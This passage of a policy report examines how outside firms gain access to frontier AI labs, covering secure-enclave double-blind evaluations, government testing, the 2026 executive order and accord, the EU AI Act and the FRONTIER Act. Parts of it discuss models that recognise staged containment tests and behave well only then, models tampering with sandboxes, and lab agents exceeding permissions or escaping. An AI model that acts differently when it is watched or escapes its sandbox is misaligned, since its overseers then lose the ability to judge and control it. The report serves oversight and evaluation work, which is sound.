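A firm that installs its software at a lab usually has to trust the figures the lab reports back. Secure computing can partly solve this by showing the firm which program ran and releasing only the results both sides agreed on. Its main tool is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. (The draft SL5 standard uses "weight enclaves" to mean entire facilities.) In 2026 two outside organisations used secure enclaves to test a Google model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. But that model ran on a single chip, and no pilot has yet used a frontier model at full scale.

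### Two sets of secrets

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, just as labs need to protect their weights. If an evaluator sends its questions through an API, the lab can read them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. That model would then score well because it had already seen the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. A lab can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator cannot check, and the questions could still leak by accident.

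A leaked containment test could do worse than inflate a score, because a model trained on a description of a staged escape might recognise the next one and behave well for that reason. A startup also has a commercial reason to keep its tests secret, since they may be most of what it has to sell. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods neglect the evaluator's privacy, which makes it hard to trust an evaluation's independence or its results.

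### What each option protects

| Option | How it works | The lab's secrets | The evaluator's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | The lab runs the model and returns selected internals, or lets the evaluator retrain it | The weights stay on the lab's servers, but the internals may give some of them away | The lab can see every input |
| Locked-down room | The evaluator works at the lab, on its devices | The weights stay in the building | The lab can see what runs on its devices |
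| Remote secure environment | The evaluator sends a question or some code, the lab approves it, and only the answer returns | The evaluator learns only the approved answers | The lab reads the question |
| Secure enclave with attestation | Both sides send encrypted material to a processor that proves what software it is running | The evaluator cannot read the weights | The lab cannot read the tests |

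A research API would probably help outside firms soonest, because a lab could build it from tools its own researchers already use. Apollo Research and AVERI want labs to offer "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator weaken a model's internal signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic has done this with two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An outside firm could repeat the experiment without holding the weights. But Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output) might reconstruct some of its weights.

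*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible". By late 2026 METR was working on site at Anthropic, so the obstacle was more the labs' willingness than the technology. A lab can also ask for a "clean team", as Brundage and colleagues call it, whose members see confidential material but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

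Outsiders can use remote environments to study training data as well as models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets researchers get answers to approved questions without learning anything else about the owner's system. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outsiders used PySyft to run their own tests on a non-public training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI. A frontier lab could use the same method to let an outside firm search its training records for cases where misbehaviour was rewarded.

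### One enclave evaluation

Suppose a nonprofit wants to put 1,000 secret questions to a lab's unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides would do the following:

1. The lab describes how the model takes its inputs, or supplies a fake model, so that the nonprofit can write code that will work with the real one.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. The only special power this gives that side is to switch the enclave off.
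3. The chip issues a signed statement of the software it is running. Both sides check the statement before they send anything secret.
4. The lab sends its weights and code through an encrypted channel, and the nonprofit sends its questions and code.
5. Each side reads the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on, and shuts down. The chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

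The signed statement is called an attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The attestation contains a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone makes any change to the software. Each side also supplies a random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

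A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which one to expect. The software needs to be public, and everyone who builds it from the source code has to get an identical copy. Otherwise the nonprofit knows that the machine is running some fixed program, but not which one.

Reading each other's code is harder because the code that runs a lab's model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the lab black out the sensitive parts. A tool would then check that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. If none of these operations can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either. The evaluator could hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

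### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker, which writes the lowest layers of software and does not publish the source code. They also have to assume it will not collude with the company that runs the machines. This is usually reasonable, because the two are separate businesses with reputations to lose.

In Google's pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators depended on Google to vouch for a machine meant to keep secrets from Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and two other gaps. AVERI could not inspect some of the model's code, because rewriting all of it in open operations would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. Nobody could independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, although its source is open. The pilot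 probably gave good protection against accidental leaks, but less against a lab determined to read the questions. Renting the machine from a company that is neither the lab nor the evaluator would help.

The evaluator also has to trust the lab to load the right model. A chip can fingerprint a file of weights, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether the lab's own agents run on that file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for public models. The enclave publishes the audit result with the model's fingerprint in a public log. The lab then serves the model from an enclave too, and each user gets proof that the answer came from the audited model. To extend this to internal agents, a lab would have to run them in enclaves and let an outsider check the proofs.

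### The pilots

| Pilot | Hardware | Model | Test | Cost or time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's models | Five rows of a biology dataset | 28 minutes | The process worked, without real secrets |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | 51.4% on a knowledge test |
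| Google, AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused prompts from a safety benchmark | Not published | The process worked; no scores published |
| Google and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore | Not published | The process worked; no scores published |

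OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the 2024 pilot gave useful feedback but did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. The two organisations spent nearly all of the 28 minutes agreeing on the computation, even with everybody on the same call.

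The Cambridge prototype was expensive mainly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. The same work cost $2.61 on those processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. (The paper's conclusion lists the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio without the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48 by the same figures.) The prototype also produced only 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, generating a million-token transcript would take more than six days, so this design is of little use for testing agents. The enclave hardly affected the answers, since the same compressed model scored 52.6% on the knowledge test without it.

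Enclaves on GPUs should add much less overhead, but estimates vary widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect it could be as low as five times, while both OpenMined papers give less than 5%. The lower figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and neither pilot measured it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports tests in which encrypted transfers between the main processor and the GPU were the main cause of slowdown. A small model that fits in one GPU's memory needs few such transfers, so 5% may be right for Flash Lite and too low for a much larger model.

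Google calls its model "frontier class" in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each. At that size, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues say frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and name clusters of enclaves as the next step.

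### Leaks and repeated queries

Someone who cannot read an enclave's memory may still learn from a side channel, such as how long its operations take. Researchers have found several such flaws in enclaves. In a cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal something about the model's design. A lab can reduce the risk to its weights by hosting the enclave in its own building, but this gives it physical access to the machine holding the evaluator's tests. That is probably a sensible compromise, since theft of the weights would do far more harm than theft of the tests.

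Results can leak secrets even if the enclave works perfectly. Suppose a lab releases a model's activations only as an average over at least 999 prompts, because individual values might help someone rebuild the weights. An evaluator asks for the average over 1,000 prompts, *A*, and then over the same prompts with one left out, *B*. Then 1,000*A* − 999*B* gives the exact activations for the missing prompt, although both requests followed the rule. The lab can limit the number of requests, fix the prompts in advance or add random noise to the answers, but each makes the research less informative.

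Labs can also exploit repetition by running a test many times and publishing only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a lab that did this with 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would on average be about 3 points too high. An enclave would still correctly attest to that score. The evaluator would at least know about the other 26 runs, because it has to approve each one, and everyone else could see them in a public log.

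### Approval and free exploration

Enclaves are much better suited to a fixed set of questions, which the two sides approve once, than to exploratory research. A researcher looking for an unknown problem might change the code 20 times in a day. If each change took as long to approve as the 2024 test did, approvals alone would take about nine hours. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

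Interpretability research is probably the hardest kind to support with secure computing, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Researchers can debug their code on a fake model, but it has none of the real model's odd behaviour. The lab and the researcher could approve a family of experiments in advance and cap how much data may leave, but the lab would have to set the cap without knowing what the researcher will find. Apollo Research and AVERI expect that isolated environments could support this kind of access, but leave the technical details to future research.

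Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model during a test. If the model tampered with its sandbox, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test, whereas ordinary attestation measures each layer of software as it loads. They warn in their paper that an administrator with access could change the code after the chip had issued its statement, and a capable model might do the same.

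### What an enclave cannot reveal

An enclave could solve part of the problem facing firms that sell monitors. The lab could load its logs and its reviewers' verdicts, and the enclave would release only the false-alarm rate and the share of staged attacks the monitor caught. The firm would know that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the lab had loaded all its logs. For example, OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators a partial sample. An enclave would have analysed that sample correctly and signed the result without showing that the sample was incomplete.

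Most of what an outsider needs to judge containment is also in the outside-the-box material that Casper and colleagues describe, not in the weights. An enclave holding the complete weights would not show who can switch off a monitor, how soon anyone reads its alerts, or what engineers did when they saw alarming reasoning during training. A lab could also load its written procedures, but these describe what staff are supposed to do. An outsider has to talk to staff to find out what they actually do, or what they noticed and never wrote down.

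## Can governments obtain access for private firms?

An outside firm can't use an API, a desk at the lab or an enclave unless the lab agrees. A government could help by testing models itself and sharing what it learns, by hiring private firms to test under the government's access, or by legally requiring labs to admit outsiders. Britain and the United States test unreleased models themselves, but there is little sign that either has included private firms in this testing. The European Union can appoint outside experts and fine a lab that refuses them access. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further, but it has not become law.

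### Governments that test models themselves

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No British law requires labs to take part, so the institute negotiates for access as METR and Apollo do, although it has more money and can work with the intelligence services.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover joint research and tests before and after release. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed with the UK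 institute on the same day, on broader terms.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST gives no breakdown by lab or model, so the count could include many short tests or repeated tests of one model. But CAISI's access is good in at least one respect, because labs frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Outside firms have had to negotiate for such versions one model at a time.

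Evaluators from other parts of the government may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a task force of experts from several agencies. NIST's announcement does not mention private evaluators. An outside firm benefits from this work only indirectly, for example if a lab fixes a weakness that CAISI found or NIST publishes guidance based on what it learns.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Under the order, access would work as follows:

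1. A lab asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of cyber tests.
2. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The lab and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

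The order's 30 days end when the lab releases the model to partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If a lab plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, for example, the government could have it from 30 January. Thirty days contain about 21 weekdays, close to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

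The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It also ties the government's access to a planned release, so a lab that intends to keep a model for its own use would have no release date to count back from. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would probably not have been covered.

Private firms can get access under the order only as trusted partners. Their early access is meant "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", so they are mainly organisations that would use the model to defend their own or their customers' systems. Anthropic was already running a similar scheme for its Mythos model when the order came out. Fortune (2026) describes the scheme's partners as a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and reports that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations.

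A security startup might qualify as a partner if it protects hospitals or power companies. It could then learn, weeks in advance, what attackers will be able to do. But it would be using the model as a customer does. The order gives partners no right to examine how the lab contains the model, or even to test the model with its safeguards off.

Startups have difficulty finding out how to apply. The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the White House met the big labs that week to clear up confusion about the rules, but was keeping the rulebook private, which made smaller labs unhappy. If small developers could not see the rules, an outside containment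 firm was even less likely to.

### Firms hired to test for a government

A government with access to a model could bring in a contractor to do some of the testing. This would suit a small firm, because the lab would have to vet and negotiate with only the government, and the government, rather than the lab, would pay the firm.

Governments have hired private evaluators, but mostly to build tests. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute, announced partnerships with ARC Evals (now METR), Apollo Research and the security company Trail of Bits. In 2025 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks that included cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither arrangement is known to have given a contractor access to an unreleased frontier model.

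The nearest documented case is OpenMined's 2024 enclave pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic, which used GPT-2 as a stand-in. Some contractors may have done more in secret, since neither the institutes nor the labs have much reason to publicise such work.

A contractor would face three obstacles that a government tester does not. One is the lab's agreement with the institute. The June order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use. A lab that accepted those terms for government employees might not want a startup to see the same model, especially one that also works for its competitors. The institute would still need the lab's permission to share its access.

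The next obstacle is clearance. Governments classify information whose release could damage national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. NIST says CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and the NSA's cyber tests are also classified. In the United States, individuals and companies can't apply for clearance on their own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor them, and the checks can take many months. Foreign ownership or foreign staff make clearance harder to get, which matters because many researchers in this field work outside their own countries.

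Suppose a ten-person startup wins a contract to test how well a new model can break into power stations. The government sponsors the company and four of its staff, all American citizens. These four can work only in an approved room on approved computers. The other six, who may include the founder, can't see the model's results or help fix a test that goes wrong.

The last obstacle is confidentiality after the work ends. The four researchers could not publish a classified finding, describe it to another lab or use it to improve the startup's products in any way that revealed it. Even an unclassified finding might contain the lab's trade secrets. The firm would gain experience, income and a good reference from the agency, but little it could show to investors. That is a serious drawback for a firm that sells defences, but less serious for one that sells only testing, because the government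 could become a regular customer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

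The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is much closer to containment work than CAISI's tests of dangerous abilities are. The controls are supposed to cover models during both training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, that description would require the auditor to examine a lab's internal agents.

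Nothing in the accord entitles the auditor to do so. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. In practice, each lab will choose its own auditor and decide what that auditor sees. OpenAI has already presented its narrow November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

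The accord now at least has deadlines. On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor hired at the end of December could therefore spend a month at the lab before the minimum standards exist. That is enough time to plan the work, but the lab might also write standards to match what it already does.

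With the deadline four weeks away, a lab that has to hire somebody will probably extend an existing contract or call a large consultancy, because vetting an unfamiliar startup takes longer. The accord may still help new firms later, since six companies have now publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, and a board committee that receives a superficial report can ask for a more thorough one.

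### Laws that require access

Only a law can get an outsider into a lab that wants to keep everybody out. The main measures that do or would do this are below.

| Measure | Who must give access | What the outsider can see | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | 2 August 2026 |
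| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it, with exceptions | What an outside evaluator needs to test the model for severe risks | The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large frontier developers | Records, staff and systems needed to check that the lab follows its own safety framework | One year after the bill becomes law |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Very large frontier developers | Records, staff and systems needed to judge whether the safeguards are adequate | One year after the government licenses the first verifier with capacity |

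Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the lab's documents do not settle whether the lab complies with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint experts to do the evaluation on its behalf, provided they have relevant expertise and are independent of any AI provider. If a lab refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

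Under Article 92, the Commission can both hire a private tester and legally require a lab to give the tester access, which neither Britain nor the United States can do. But the Commission decides when to use this power, so a firm can't invoke it to get into a lab. The independence rule may also exclude firms that earn most of their money from labs. The Act is built around models on the EU market, so the Commission probably couldn't use Article 92 to examine a research model that a lab never releases, or the network the lab runs it on.

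The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the Act. A lab that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its riskiest models, in addition to its own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the lab looked for qualified evaluators early enough but found none. The second exception gives startups a reason to answer a lab's public call for evaluators even if they don't expect to be chosen, since a lab with several qualified applicants can't easily claim that it found none.

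The code also covers models after release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. This is probably the most useful term in the code for a small firm, because ordinary customers don't get the last two. But the access comes too late to affect a release and doesn't cover the lab's internal systems.

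### State laws and proposals in the United States

American states have done less to open labs to outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. These laws may not last in their present form, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a federal law to replace them.

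Two California bills from 2025, as introduced, took a less direct approach. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have gained some protection if sued over harm the model caused, an incentive that might have worked well for a lab worried about lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which would have helped honest auditors show that they met a standard. Neither bill would have forced a lab to admit anybody.

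### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill contains the strongest access rights of any measure described here. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and divides the bigger ones into two classes by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

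A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of anything the lab publishes under the law. The lab could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.

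The bill would also require a very large developer, meaning one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. While the auditor checks whether the lab keeps its promises, the verifier would judge whether they are good enough. The bill explicitly includes the risks of models that a lab uses internally in the verifier's work.

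Several terms are better for outsiders than anything the labs have agreed to voluntarily. The verifier would report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab could not edit the report first. The report would have to disclose any material limit on access. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only on a new finding.

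A lab that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Keeping a verifier out for a year could therefore cost a lab $365 million, which might not deter the richest labs if they had something worse to hide.

The size limits leave a gap because a company is covered only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A lab that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt from both the audit and the verifier. It would also have no public product to test, and might face no outside scrutiny at all. The bill lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

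The bill is also unclear about how much of the annual audit officials would see. One provision sends them the redacted report, but another requires a lab that redacts a publication to send the government an unredacted copy. Lawyers would probably argue over this, but Congress could easily fix it.

#### Could a startup become a verifier?

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. The Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules. Strict rules could exclude a firm that sells monitoring software to labs, and possibly a nonprofit that relies on large amounts of free model time. The annual auditor needs no licence, but neither it nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. That restriction could cover a joint business such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

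A specialised firm might do better as a subcontractor. A licensed verifier could hire it to check, for example, whether a lab's test machines have no route to the internet. The verifier would stay responsible for the whole assessment, and the subcontractor would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules. A startup may therefore have to choose between selling containment tools to labs and assessing those labs, at least until the rules are clear.

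#### Private verifiers or a government laboratory?

Supporters of the bill prefer licensed private verifiers to a government body that does all the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that somebody has to build them quickly and keep rebuilding them. It says that METR, Apollo and Transluce do the strongest independent work but depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market in which verifiers improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails in practice.

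Each lab would choose and pay its own verifier, so there is a risk that labs will shop around and strict verifiers will lose clients to lenient ones. To counter this, the bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be adequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the lab ignored its advice. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to record every weakness they find. But serious failures are rare. If a lenient verifier had a 2% chance each year of a failure that exposed it, it could expect to keep its licence for about 50 years. To catch lenient verifiers sooner, the government would have to inspect their work regularly.

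#### When could it take effect?

If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, its deadlines would still be a long way off for a startup that needs customers now. The Department of Commerce would have until late December 2027 to write the rules for verifiers, and the first annual audits would be due by July 2028. If the department licensed the first verifier in March 2028, the largest labs would have until March 2029 to hire one.

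The bill may not pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees in July and no later action by September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of his wider AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July version would displace state rules on frontier auditing generally.

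If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress is likely to be friendlier to mandatory audits, but Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

### How useful is a government as a broker?

Unlike a startup, a government can protect a lab's secrets with criminal law, supply intelligence about likely attackers, and cover many tests with one set of negotiations. Labs give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which suggests that these advantages matter. A government can also pay an evaluator, which removes one of the main reasons to doubt the evaluator's independence.

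Governments, however, have mostly used this access to answer their own questions. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes CAISI's focus as national security risks such as cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. The June order is even narrower, covering only cyber abilities. A firm working under CAISI's access would probably get very good access to the model and almost none to the lab's monitoring.

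American policy is also unstable. In early May 2026 officials were considering a rule requiring government clearance before some models could be released, which the president's chief economic adviser compared to the approval of new medicines. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that later that month the White House abruptly postponed an order it had seemed ready to sign. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. That order ruled out mandatory clearance, and the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

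Agreements with the labs change too. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The testing continued through a change of president and a change of the institute's name, which many people had not expected. But a startup could spend a year getting clearances for one programme and then find that the next administration wants something else. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, towards what the president called "self-policing".

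Secrecy is the hardest limit to remove, because it helps persuade labs to cooperate. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but for most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, outsiders know only how many there were. If CAISI has found that a common way of isolating agents does not work, a startup selling that method may not know. A government could publish such findings without naming the lab, after giving it time to fix the problem. This would help outside firms even if none of them got a clearance.

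## Who shares threat intelligence with outside firms?

An outside firm that can't see what governments learn from testing models needs other sources of warnings. The labs publish reports on people who misuse their products, several industry bodies pass on information about hackers, and since July 2026 the US government has run a clearinghouse for software flaws. A small firm can use some of these sources, but it has much more trouble finding out what the labs' own agents have done.

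### What a containment firm needs to know

A firm that protects model weights needs to know who attacks the labs and how. Thieves might steal a password, bribe an employee or tamper with a supplier's software, and each method requires a different defence. A firm that tests safeguards needs to know how customers misuse models, for example by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests sent from many accounts.

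A firm that builds sandboxes or monitors needs records of incidents in which a lab's own agents exceeded their permissions. The useful details are what the agent was asked to do, what it was allowed to do, how it got out, how long it took anyone to notice, and what stopped it. Near misses are almost as useful and probably more common.

The number of incidents a firm knows about also matters. Suppose one kind of escape makes up 5% of all agent incidents. If a firm knows about eight incidents chosen at random, the chance that at least one is of that kind is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With 80, the number California's attorney general has alleged at OpenAI, the chance is about 98%. Public incidents are not a random sample, and many of them had a victim outside the lab. A firm that studies only these will learn little about agents that misbehaved inside the lab.

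### The main channels

| Channel | Who receives the information | What flows through it | Can a small firm take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' public threat reports | Anybody | Cases of misuse that the lab has chosen | Yes, by reading them |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The forum's members | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Not unless it develops frontier models |
| Sector information-sharing centres | Member companies, usually in one industry | Warnings about attackers and their methods | Usually, if it works in the sector and pays any fee |
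| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Software makers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Software flaws and their fixes | It can probably report flaws, but may not receive them |
| Project Glasswing and Daybreak | Defenders the lab has approved | Restricted models, and some lessons from using them | Only if the lab approves it |

OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. In a November 2025 report, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The report showed defenders how far an attacker could automate a break-in. But some security researchers complained that it left out technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could have searched for on their own networks. A lab may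 give officials more information, or give it to them sooner. Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to threat-intelligence material, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier AI, threats to it, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement could cover a lab's own agents, since an agent that learns to escape its sandbox has a worrying capability. But outsiders can't see what the members exchange, and a startup that only defends models can't join. Such a startup might still benefit if a member used a warning to decide what to buy or test.

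Ordinary cybersecurity relies heavily on information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect warnings from companies in one industry and pass them to the other companies. Banks have had one since 1999. If a bank's staff receive a new kind of fraudulent email, the bank can send the details to the centre, often without its name attached, and other banks can block the email the same day. A containment startup could apply to join the centre for information technology companies. It would then learn about hackers who target technology firms, which would help it protect itself and its customers.

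The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-specific centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, had already started a scheme for sharing AI incidents in October 2024. The scheme accepts reports from anyone and circulates anonymised versions among trusted contributors, so a small firm can take part if it has an incident to report. But MITRE designed it mainly for attacks on AI systems in use, and it depends on labs voluntarily reporting what happens internally.

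### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that President Trump's order of 2 June required. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. Its purpose is to deal with the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes how it fits into the existing system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. A flaw moves through it roughly as follows:

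1. Somebody finds a flaw with an AI model and reports it.
2. Gold Eagle checks the report and removes duplicates, so that ten companies scanning the same program don't open ten cases.
3. If the report meets CISA's rules for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, the agency's existing platform. Under coordinated disclosure, the software's maker learns of the flaw privately and gets time to fix it before the public hears.
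4. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent and help to distribute the fixes.

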